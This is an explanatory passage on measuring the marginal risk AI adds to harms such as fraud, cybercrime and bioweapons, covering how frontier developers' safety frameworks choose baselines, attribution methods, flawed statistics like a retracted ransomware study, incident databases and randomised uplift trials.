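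The baseline was ambiguous from the start. An earlier policy brief by the same group, also summarised in the proceedings, recommended comparing open models with closed models or with older technology. The comparison with closed models includes only the harm that a company running a closed model would have stopped, for instance by cutting off the user, while the comparison with older technology also includes the harm that a closed model would have added.

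Companies then began using the comparison to decide how strict their own safeguards should be. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a developer watches for and what it will do if a model has them. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 explicitly or implicitly assessed risk relative to competitors' models. Several of those frameworks have since changed.

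### What the companies compare with

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model counted as critical only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model", which is a but-for test that leaves every other model in place. A dangerous model could therefore have fallen below the threshold because a rival's model was just as dangerous.

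In April 2026, Meta dropped "uniquely enable" as its main standard. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the main question is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, meaning that it is a material factor. Like "materially contribute" in the state laws, this can cover help with a harm that would have happened anyway. "Uniquely enable" remains only in part of the definition of the critical tier. Meta also softened the consequences, from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical tier and from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" at the tier below. More models are likely to meet the new standard, but meeting it no longer rules out a release if safeguards bring the risk back down.

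Meta uses two baselines in the same document. The document covers only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that people could not bring about at the same scale or cost without general-purpose AI. But the control group in Meta's uplift studies may use existing AI models, so a model no better than last year's would show no uplift. The document's fraud scenario covers scams that AI makes much cheaper or faster to run on a large scale, so speeding up a harm can count there if the losses are big enough.

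OpenAI takes competitors into account more openly. Under the marginal-risk section of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), it may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer did and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to back that up. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

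OpenAI (2026) said in May that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach. For known biological and chemical threats, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published the same month to meet new legal requirements, compares the help a model gives a novice with that of "tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic's policy describes a specialist's role in making novel weapons by comparison with a world without today's AI, and gives the best models of 2023 as its example. The same model could therefore seem more helpful against OpenAI's baseline than against Anthropic's.

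Google states its baseline most clearly. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has thresholds for cyberattacks, for manipulation and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each requires "additional expected harm at severe scale", which a footnote defines relative to a world without generative AI. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced the manipulation threshold, which is newer than the others, in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. It covers models that people could use to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. Anterola and colleagues compared companies' cyber thresholds and found that Google's specified a counterfactual and OpenAI's did not.

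Google uses the no-AI baseline only to decide whether a model is dangerous. When it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider what other public models can do. Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", after consulting the government. The February 2026 version dropped the promise to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

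In exchange, if Anthropic judges that the industry's overall risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is low, the policy requires it to publish what it knows about competitors and how that affected its decision. If the comparison played a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to delay development, if necessary, to match competitors with strong safety measures, so competitors' practices can raise its standards as well as lower them.

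| Company | What it measures a model against | What a competitor's model can change |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Tools without general-purpose AI; existing AI in uplift studies | The result of an uplift study |
| OpenAI | Tools of 2021, for known biological and chemical threats | How strict its safeguards are |
| Google | No generative AI | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Anthropic | AI of 2023 (as an example), for novel weapons; past progress, for AI research | Whether it goes ahead, and how strict its safeguards are |

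Someone reading that a model "poses little additional risk" therefore has to find out which column the statement belongs to.

### Is a reckless competitor an excuse?

Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but they object to using competitors as the baseline. To justify lowering its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker, a company has to show that the competitor's model is dangerous enough, that its safeguards really are weaker, and that copying them would not raise the total risk much. Companies struggle to establish how dangerous even their own models are. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections because it could not yet tell whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. It would know less about a rival's model, whose maker may keep some safeguards secret and exaggerate the model's abilities in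 a press release.

Filtering one chatbot leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals know about a model with weaker safeguards, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Suppose a filter turns away 100 gangs, and a competitor's unfiltered chatbot is just as good. If 80 gangs switch and 20 give up, the filter still prevents the harm those 20 would have done with AI.

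The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, a competitor's equally bad chatbot doesn't protect the people using this one, so loosening the safeguards adds harm in proportion to the number of users.

Some critics reject the whole line of reasoning and compare AI developers to virus laboratories. In their example, a laboratory is so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and its managers discover that another laboratory is just as careless. Hardly anyone would say that this makes the first laboratory's conduct acceptable.

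Marginal risk doesn't excuse the second laboratory in this example either. If each laboratory has a 1% chance of an escape in a month and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one escape is 1.99%. The second laboratory therefore adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as if it were the only one. Biosecurity researchers sometimes accept that another laboratory adds little risk when several already work with the same virus, as Williams and colleagues note, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

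A low marginal risk excuses a developer only when the harm it might cause overlaps with harm that others might cause. Suppose each of three developers independently has an 80% chance of building a system able to kill everyone, the first such system decides the outcome, and there is a 90% chance that it is out of control. The chance of disaster is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two, and about 89.3% with three. All three developers could truthfully say at the same time that withdrawing alone would lower the risk by less than three percentage points.

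Defenders of the competitor baseline have two good replies. First, absolute risk is much harder to estimate. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so there are few cases to count, whereas a trial can show that a chatbot doubles a novice's chance of completing some step even if nobody knows how many novices will try. Second, a redundant safeguard may protect nobody. If an equally good model without a filter is free to download, and everyone who wants it knows where to find it, a filter mostly inconveniences honest users.

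Whether these replies succeed depends on whether the competitor's conduct is fixed. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as taking account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". That fits a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers. It fits badly with a release that a competitor is still considering, because the competitor's decision may depend on what Anthropic does. If each company treats the others' risks as unavoidable, all of them can end up with safeguards that none would have chosen alone. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, in which the least careful company sets the standard. They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut its safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers. European transport regulation does use a comparison, but as a minimum standard that requires a new system to be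 at least as safe as existing ones.

An assessor outside the companies can choose the baseline by asking who is making the decision. A competitor's published model belongs in the baseline if one company is deciding alone, but not if a regulator is considering a rule that would bind both companies, because the rule would also change what the competitor does.

### Ten small steps

Comparing each model with the one before has a separate problem, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has called "risk creep". Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises scam losses by no more than 5% over the model it replaces. Ten releases each raise them by exactly 5%, so all ten pass. Losses that began at $100 million a year end at

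$100 million × 1.05¹⁰ = $162.9 million

which is a rise of 63%. A developer that went straight to the tenth model would have failed the test by a wide margin, and by releasing nine models on the way it never fails. The ten releases could also come from ten companies in the same year, each a little better than the last, with nobody having added more than 5%.

The simplest remedy is to keep a second, fixed baseline alongside the moving one. If the regulator also capped the total rise since the start at 20%, the first three releases would pass, taking the total to 15.8%, but the fourth would fail, taking it to 21.6%. Anthropic has to discuss the remaining absolute risk for each threat model in reports every three to six months. These should reveal a build-up if its estimates are good enough. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the reports cover both overall and marginal risk.

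Under a fixed cap, the company with the fourth release is refused permission to do what the first three did. It will ask why the whole burden should fall on whoever comes last, so the regulator needs a way to divide the total among the companies.

### Two models, either of which would do

Suppose a gang uses a chatbot to steal $10,000. It could have used either model A or model B, but would have stolen nothing if it had neither. Without A, the gang would have used B and still stolen $10,000, and without B it would have used A. Each model therefore has a marginal effect of zero, even though the two together have a marginal effect of $10,000. Adding up the separate effects would wrongly suggest that AI had nothing to do with the theft.

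As with the two forest fires, the harm is overdetermined, but now the question is how much of it to assign to each model. The Shapley method, which some risk modellers use to split a rise in cyber risk among its factors, adds the contributors one at a time, credits each with the resulting increase in the total, and averages that credit over every possible order. If A comes first, A adds $10,000 and B adds nothing, and if B comes first, the amounts are reversed. The average is $5,000 each. With ten interchangeable models, each would get $1,000.

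The shares always add up to the total, and contributors in identical positions get identical shares. That makes the method useful for dividing a bill, such as a levy on AI companies to compensate victims, or for publishing a table of shares that doesn't count the same harm twice.

It does not show what would happen if one model disappeared. Withdrawing A alone would prevent none of the theft, rather than $5,000 of it, while withdrawing both would prevent all $10,000. The table adds a second case, in which the gang needs both models, for example because only A can write in the victims' language and only B can imitate a voice.

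| | Harm prevented by removing A | Harm prevented by removing B | Harm prevented by removing both | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model is enough | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| The gang needs both | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

The shares are the same in both rows, but the right policy is different. If the gang needs both models, a regulator can stop the theft by restricting whichever is easier to restrict. If either model is enough, restricting one won't stop the theft unless the other is restricted too.

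The shares also depend on whom the assessor counts as a contributor. If A's developer had released two versions of its model, each good enough alone, each of the three models would get a third, and the developer's share would rise from a half to two thirds even though the theft was the same. The assessor might also count the gang, since no theft happens without it. With the original two models, the gang would then get two thirds of the $10,000 and each model would get a sixth.

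A half share of the harm also doesn't mean half the blame. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. As with the two fires, some courts would hold every mine owner liable. An even division would give each owner a fifth, but it would leave out how dusty each mine was, how long he worked there, and which owners knew of the danger and did nothing.

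## Estimating the harm that was already there

Whichever baseline an assessor chooses, someone has to estimate it. The example of one chatbot and five baselines took the numbers as given, but nobody has a record of the scam losses a country would have had without AI. An assessor usually starts from a base rate, which is how often an event happens in the relevant population before accounting for AI's role, and projects it to the period in question. The errors in this process can easily be larger than AI's effect.

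### Whom to count, and what

Suppose an assessor wants to know how likely a 75-year-old man is to lose money to a telephone scam this year. His number is on a list that criminals trade. The yearly rate might be 1% among adults, 2% among people over 70 and 10% among people on the list. All three rates could be accurate, and he belongs to all three groups. Statisticians call the group that supplies the rate the reference class, and there is no formula for choosing the right one.

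The reference class for a claim about AI should match the people the claim covers. If a bank claims that chatbots have raised losses among its customers, the national rate is a poor baseline, because those customers may be older or richer than average. But a narrow class contains few cases, so its count can vary a lot by chance. The telephone gang averages ten victims a month, but even if nothing about it changes, it will find 14 or more in about one month in eight. The record for May alone is therefore a weak guide to June, and the assessor would do better to average the gang's monthly counts over a year, or the counts of several similar gangs.

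Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, offer a template that makes these choices explicit. The assessor fills in who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. For the scam, the question becomes how many of the adults who get a call from someone posing as their bank transfer money in a year. It matters to specify the calls because losses can rise when criminals make more calls or when each call works better, and a raw count of victims doesn't separate the two.

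Their worked example is about people in the United States who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimate that chatbots encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Conversations on the subject grew from 4 million to 12 million over the same period, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about a third. The estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to its rivals, but they still show that the count of harmful conversations can grow while the rate falls. A baseline without AI would have to cover what the same people would have done with no chatbot to talk to, and neither the count nor the rate does that.

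An assessor also has to define harm the same way on both sides of a comparison. In their study of cybercrime damage, Lukosiute and colleagues count the money criminals take, the cost of cleaning up after an attack and the cost of defence. They leave out lost business, stolen designs and victims' distress because these are hard to price. They include online fraud as well as hacking, partly because criminals often use stolen data to commit fraud. Other choices would be reasonable, but switching between them would distort the comparison. Dropping defence spending from only the second year's total, for example, would make the damage appear to fall by about $100 billion.

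### Victims, complaints and headline totals

Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates of cybercrime damage. They took seven directly from their sources and worked out the other 20 from narrower data. The published totals ran from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. To explain such a spread, they break the total into parts:

total damage = sum, over each type of crime, of (possible victims) × (share who become victims) × (average loss)

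Police complaints undercount harm because most victims never complain. Britain's National Crime Agency puts the reporting rate at around 14%, and the FBI's complaint total implies worldwide losses of $70 billion if 90% of cases reach the FBI, or $630 billion if only 10% do. Changes in reporting can also be mistaken for changes in crime. If the share of victims who complain rises from 10% to 12%, complaints rise by 20% even if the number of victims stays the same.

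Security companies often publish totals without a method. One company, eSentire, put the cost of cybercrime in 2024 at $9.5 trillion without explaining how it got there, and companies that sell protection gain publicity from large figures. Even a total with a published method may not be usable. The research organisation RAND built three models in 2018, with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. At the highest total, cybercrime would cost about 22% of everything the world produces. RAND's second model treated all assets as exposed to attack, including, as RAND pointed out, cornfields. The third took about 900 incidents serious enough to enter a commercial database and assumed that every business in the same sector lost the same fraction of its revenue. Lukosiute and colleagues read these models as estimates of what attackers could destroy in the worst case, which was closer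 to RAND's purpose.

Surveys of victims avoid most of this. Researchers pick people or businesses at random, including those who never complained, ask whether they were victims and how much they lost, and scale up the results. But victims may report losses that their bank later refunds, and a small sample contains few victims. An Australian survey based its average loss on 40 people.

### Three sources, $500 billion

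No survey covers every kind of victim, so Lukosiute and colleagues combine three sources.

| Part of the damage | Where the figure comes from | Estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and public bodies: theft and clean-up | British government survey of 2,180 businesses, 2025 | $200 billion |
| Individuals: money stolen | Academic survey of about 10,000 American adults, 2020 | $200 billion |
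| Defence | Market estimates of spending on cybersecurity | $100 billion |
| Total | | $500 billion |

The business figure starts from the British survey, in which 43% of businesses had suffered a breach or attack in the past year. Of those, 16% had a bad outcome such as stolen money or lost files, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average:

43% × 16% × £8,260 = £568, or about $726, per business

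$726 × 3 × 1.43 million businesses × 1.8 × 32 = about $179 billion

The factor of 1.8 adds the public sector and the factor of 32 scales Britain up to the world, both in proportion to the size of the economy. The factor of 3 is a judgement about how much the other attacks add, because the survey asked only about the worst incident and the average business that had been attacked reported about 20 attacks. If the worst incident were the only costly one, the world total would be about $60 billion. If all 20 were as bad as the worst, it would be about $1.2 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues think the truth is nearer the low end, since a few bad incidents probably account for most of the cost, but they say they are highly uncertain.

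For individuals, the American survey covered six kinds of crime and found an average loss of $49.27 per adult:

$49.27 × 1.25 (inflation) ÷ 30% × 267 million adults × 3.8 (United States to world) = about $208 billion

Dividing by 30% adjusts for the kinds of crime that the survey left out. This step is also shaky, because according to the study, the six crimes' share of complaints by individuals fell from about 30% in 2019 to 14% in 2024, as investment and cryptocurrency scams grew. Dividing by 14% would put individual losses at nearly $450 billion. Market researchers' estimates of cybersecurity spending centre on about $200 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues assume that half of this pays for cleaning up after attacks, which the business figure already covers.

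Their 90% interval for the total runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That width seems about right for a calculation with so many judgements in it, and it is much more useful than a range of $10 billion to $10 trillion. However, this isn't a baseline without AI, because although the survey of individuals dates from 2020, the survey of businesses dates from 2025, when criminals already had ChatGPT.

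### Why a 20% rise would not show

If AI raised cybercrime damage by 20%, the extra $100 billion would be small compared with the $900 billion width of the interval around the estimate. Repeating the estimate after such a rise would give a new interval that overlapped the old one almost completely.

A change can be detectable even when the interval is wide. If the factors of 3, 1.8 and 32 are wrong by the same proportion every year, those errors cancel when the assessor divides one year's total by another's. The error in the surveys remains, and it is large enough to hide the rise.

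In the American survey, losses from bank and card fraud make up $38.37 of the $49.27, and 1.082% of people reported them, which would be about 108 people in a sample of 10,000. If this kind of fraud rose by 20%, a second survey of the same size would find about 130 victims on average. The standard error of the difference between the two counts is about 15, so a gap of 22 is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. Each survey would need about 40,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If AI worked mainly by increasing the average loss rather than the number of victims, the sample would probably have to be larger still, because a few victims lose far more than the rest.

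The business survey has the same problem, since fewer than 80 large companies gave cost figures. Including or leaving out one company with 100,000 employees could change the average more than AI does.

Even a 2% rise would add $10 billion of damage a year, but detecting a rise that small in the bank fraud figures would require surveys of about 3.7 million people. Lukosiute and colleagues therefore recommend watching for other signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software, criminals discussing AI tools in their forums, and changes in whom fraud operations hire. These signs would show that criminals were using AI, but not how much harm it had added.

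### From AI-involved to AI-attributable

Counting every AI-involved attack as attributable to AI is an error, even when the total is hard to measure. Correcting it requires one more number, the risk ratio (RR), which is the rate of harm with AI divided by the rate without it.

If attackers who used AI carried out 800 of 1,000 attacks, and AI let them carry out 11 attacks in the time 10 used to take, the risk ratio is 1.1. Without AI, the same attackers would have carried out about 727 of the 800 attacks (800 ÷ 1.1). The other 73, about 7% of the 1,000, are attributable to AI.

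The same steps work for any numbers. If there are N attacks and a share p involve AI, then pN attacks involve AI, and pN ÷ RR of them would have happened anyway. Subtracting and dividing by N gives

attributable fraction = p × (RR − 1) ÷ RR

Epidemiologists use this formula to work out how much of a disease a risk factor such as smoking accounts for. *Bias assessment and correction for Levin’s population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the epidemiologist Miettinen and explains it as the share of cases exposed to the risk factor, multiplied by how much lower those people's risk would have been without it.

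| Risk ratio | Attributable share, if 80% of attacks involve AI |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 1.1 | 7% |
| 1.5 | 27% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 5 | 64% |

The attributable share gets close to 80% only when the risk ratio is very large, meaning that almost none of the attackers who used AI could have attacked without it.

The formula assumes that the risk ratio measures only AI's effect, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose gangs that use AI carry out 11 attacks a month and gangs that don't carry out 5.5. The risk ratio is then 2 and the attributable share is 40%. But if the gangs that use AI already carried out 10 attacks a month before adopting it, the true ratio is 1.1 and the share is 7%. Epidemiologists call this confounding. In medicine they would adjust for it with data on each patient, but criminals don't provide such data.

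The risk ratio also has to apply to the attackers who actually use AI. Ferguson and colleagues give an example in which a risk factor triples the risk of disease in one group and raises it by half in another. Using the average ratio for the whole population gives an attributable share of 35%, but the correct share is 38%, because the group harmed most is overrepresented among the people exposed to the factor. With AI, a mismatched ratio could be too high or too low. For example, if beginners gain more from a chatbot than experts do, a ratio measured on experts would be too low for a group of attackers that includes many beginners.

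The formula also assumes that one gang's use of AI does not affect other gangs' attacks. If a gang uses AI to empty an account that a rival would have emptied the next day, its extra attack replaces one of the rival's, and the formula overstates the total effect. The formula counts attacks, so an assessor measuring financial losses has to use the share of losses and a ratio of losses instead. It also does not count cases that AI only hastened within the period, although *Estimation of attributable fractions for time-to-event outcomes* gives a version for studies that record when each case occurred.

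### The paper that put AI behind 80% of ransomware

In April 2025, a research group at MIT's Sloan School of Management published a working paper with the security company Safe Security, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). It covered ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The paper reported that AI drove 80.83% of ransomware attacks, or 2,272 out of 2,811.

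Siegel and colleagues got the number by labelling eight gangs "AI-enabled" and counting every attack by those gangs in 2024, beginning with 815 by a gang called LockBit. The eight totals add up to exactly 2,272. This method would have counted all of a gang's attacks that year even if the gang had used a chatbot only once, to polish a ransom note.

The 2,811 is also a problem because it exactly matches the 2024 attack total for the ten gangs in another of the paper's tables, which adds Play and Medusa to the first eight. The 80.83% therefore appears to be the eight gangs' share of attacks by those ten gangs, excluding every other ransomware gang.

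Security researchers who follow these gangs objected. Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reported. He said he monitored many of the gangs and denied that almost all the major ones used AI. He also noted that the paper treated Emotet, malware that had been gone for years, as driven by AI. Marcus Hutchins, who tracks such gangs for a living, complained that the paper counted any gang known to use AI "for anything in any capacity" and never explained how its authors knew. By his account, some of the gangs on its lists had disappeared before 2023, one of them before the first GPT model came out. The paper's other examples of AI-powered attacks include WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017.

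The wording had also become stronger with each retelling. The paper's statistics cover attacks by gangs that use AI, but its summary describes AI as driving the attacks. By September, Sivesind (2025) wrote on a security news site, in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence".

MIT Sloan took the paper down later in 2025 and posted a note that an update was coming. Siegel told reporters that the main points were that ransomware gangs were using AI more and that someone should find a way to measure it. Those points are reasonable, but they are very different from the 80% claim. Techzine reported that MIT had also given its blog post about the paper a more neutral title, and that critics saw a possible conflict of interest because two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which funded the work. Two of the paper's four authors worked at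 Safe Security.

Better labelling would have fixed only part of this. If the eight gangs had used AI in only one attack in ten, the share of attacks involving AI would fall from 80% to 8%, and with a risk ratio of 1.1, the share attributable to AI would be under 1%. Even if investigators had found AI in all 2,272 attacks, they would still have needed to know how many the gangs would have carried out without it. LockBit's attacks fell from 1,151 in 2023 to 815 in 2024, so if it adopted AI in between, something else must have held it back.

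### What incident databases count

Databases of AI incidents can miss harms, although they look like a more careful source because an editor or a program has checked each entry. An incident reaches a database only if it passes through what Mengesha and colleagues describe as a series of filters. Someone has to notice the harm and recognise that AI was involved. A record has to survive and reach someone who will report it. Then the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definitions.

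The filters' effects multiply. If each of six filters let through half the cases that reached it, fewer than 2 in 100 would end up in the database. If each filter then let through 55%, perhaps because journalists had become more interested in AI, the number of entries would rise by 77% with no change in harm.

Some harms are much more likely to be reported than others. A chatbot that shocks an American user with a cruel answer will probably make the news, but a credit-scoring system that marks down certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never appear. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes an insurance market for AI, describes two opposing biases in the AI Incident Database. Public attention produces more reports, while routine use makes individual incidents less newsworthy. The paper's guess is that under-reporting is much the stronger effect.

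Over-counting also happens. The OECD's monitor collects news stories automatically and groups those that appear within four days of each other, so a story about a lawsuit six months after a death can become a second incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three cases were left.

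The monitor also records hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. One entry, OECD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Drive Surge in Global Business Risks*, records a report in which the telephone company Vodafone warned that the cost of cybercrime would rise by 50% in three years. The entry is not based on any particular attack. When Mengesha and colleagues checked the monitor, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so a chart combining them would show 58% more events than one counting only incidents.

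Combining incident databases removes some duplicates but doesn't fill the gaps. For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three databases into a set of 9,001 incidents, more than two thirds of which came from the OECD's monitor. The companies that provided or used the AI had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

Company reports are no better as a source. Jaworski and Sutton searched 9,821 annual reports of companies listed in Britain for *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) and found that the share mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. That rise would suggest that the danger had grown almost fifteenfold, but only seven of the reports disclosed a harm that AI had actually caused, which would suggest that there was hardly any danger.

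Databases are useful for finding cases to study and for setting a minimum for harm involving AI. If a database holds 40 genuine cases of fraud with cloned voices, there were at least 40. But the minimum for harm attributable to AI is still zero, because all 40 victims might have fallen for an ordinary caller. Mengesha and colleagues could not even tell whether cyberattacks and deepfake scams were getting worse, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and failed attempts mostly go unreported.

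### Projecting the trend and looking for a break

An assessor who has reasonable figures for the years before AI can carry them forward and compare the result with what happened. The result depends on the shape of the trend they assume. Suppose losses were $80 million in 2020, $100 million in 2021 and $125 million in 2022. A straight line through those points gives $147 million for 2023, while growth of 25% a year gives $156 million. If the actual figure was $155 million, AI either added $8 million or reduced losses by $1 million. By 2026, the two projections are $214 million and $305 million. The choice of trend matters more the further the assessor gets from the last year without AI, and three years of data are too few to show which trend is right.

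One remedy is to look for a change at a particular moment instead of judging a distant total. In an interrupted time series, the assessor fits a line with a possible break at the date when the AI arrived:

cases in month t = a + b × t + c × (1 after the break, 0 before) + d × (months since the break)

Here a is the starting level, b the old monthly growth, c a sudden jump and d a change in the growth rate. Suppose cases rose by 10 a month for two years, from 1,000 to 1,230, and then by 20 a month for a year after a chatbot came out, to 1,470. There was no jump, so c is 0, and d is 10. The old trend would have reached 1,350, so the last month had 120 extra cases.

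Testing for a break in a trend works best with a clear start date, a couple of years of monthly figures on each side, and a consistent method of recording. With fewer months, a break is hard to distinguish from seasonal variation, since fraud may rise every December. The larger difficulty is that the test detects a change without identifying its cause. If a new payment system launched in the same month as a chatbot, its effect would look the same. The effect of general-purpose AI also has no clear start date. ChatGPT was released on November 30, 2022, but criminals adopted it over months and years while the models kept improving, so its effect would be gradual and the test could easily miss it.

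Comparing early and late adopters helps separate AI's effect from events that affect everyone. Suppose a chatbot comes out in one country a year before it reaches a neighbouring country. Over that year, scams per 100,000 people rise from 100 to 130 in the first country and from 80 to 96 in the second. We can use the neighbour's 20% rise to estimate what would have happened anyway, which means the first country would have gone from 100 to 120. The chatbot therefore added 10 scams per 100,000 people, or about 8% of the 130. Unlike the formula for the attributable fraction, this calculation doesn't require knowing which scams involved AI.

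The comparison assumes that scam rates in the two countries would have changed in the same way without AI, and the assessor has to decide whether that means by the same number or by the same percentage. If the assessor assumes that both rates would have risen by 16 scams per 100,000 people, rather than by 20%, the chatbot added 14. Figures for several earlier years can show whether the two rates changed together before, though they might still have diverged for some other reason.

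The late country must also be unaffected by the AI, which is hard to ensure for crimes committed by phone or online. If scammers in the early country use the chatbot on victims in the late one, losses rise in both, and the comparison understates the harm. Comparing gangs instead of countries brings back confounding, because gangs that adopt new tools early may already have been growing faster.

Italy had something close to a natural experiment in the spring of 2023, when an order from its data protection authority kept ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. That interruption was too short to show up in most fraud figures. Italians could also reach the service by disguising their location, and scammers abroad could still use it to write to victims in Italy.

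## Estimating what AI adds: trials, expert estimates and risk models

Researchers who run a randomised uplift trial control who can use AI, whereas people could get round Italy's ban on ChatGPT. They recruit volunteers, randomly choose half to be allowed AI, give everyone the same task and compare the results. Because the choice is random, the two groups should be alike in skill, patience and everything else, so a clear difference in their results is probably due to the AI. This removes the confounding that comes from comparing criminals who chose to adopt AI with criminals who didn't.

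### What a trial has to settle first

Suppose researchers want to know what a chatbot adds to a telephone scam. They can't have volunteers defraud people, but they could ask 200 volunteers to write a scam script in an afternoon, 100 of them with the chatbot. Actors could then read the scripts to people who have agreed to receive some fake calls over the next year.

Researchers should choose trial participants to fit the threat model. Students who have never cheated anyone can reasonably stand in for a new offender who couldn't write a script without help, but not for a gang that has had working scripts for years.

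A trial's baseline is the set of tools its control group may use. If the group can search the web but not use AI, the trial compares AI with a world without it, while a group that can use last year's chatbot shows only what the new chatbot adds.

The researchers also have to decide what to count. Finished scripts are easier to count than fooled victims, but a gain on an early step often shrinks by the end. Suppose 20 of 100 beginners produce a usable script without AI, and 10 of those 20 then keep a victim on the line until the money is transferred. With the chatbot, 60 produce a usable script. If half of those 60 also succeeded on the phone, there would be 30 thefts. But the 40 extra people couldn't write a script on their own, and many of them may be no better at talking to victims. If only two of the 40 succeed, thefts rise only from 10 to 12, a fifth more, even though the number of usable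 scripts has tripled.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory tested whether AI helps beginners with hands-on work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks modelled on the production of a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Earlier laboratory studies, such as the pilot in Romero-Severson (2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*), were small, short or both.

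The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a control group that could use search engines, textbooks and videos. This group could read online forums but not post questions, and the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of. The other 77 people had the same resources plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group, so that the AI group would not be learning from scratch.

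Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues published their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

That result is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people finished in either group. The 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group would finish. At the success rate they found, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

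On the smaller measures, the AI group generally did better. It was ahead on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the control group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after the trial, when they had seen how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure.

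Participants' opinions of AI were a poor guide to its effect. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI group came to think it had helped them less, while people in the control group became more confident that it would have helped them. An assessor who had surveyed the control group instead of running a trial would have reported a growing benefit. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource.

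The trial left out much of what a real project would need. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately, without combining them into one process. Participants used AI models from mid-2025, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that newer AI could do.

The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on written questions and coding problems in biology. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. The study's figure of 4.16 times more accurate appears to be a ratio of odds. The gap between this study and the laboratory trial probably has several causes. One is that a correct answer from the AI completes a written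 task, whereas in a laboratory someone still has to carry it out.

### Hacking with a chatbot, then with an agent

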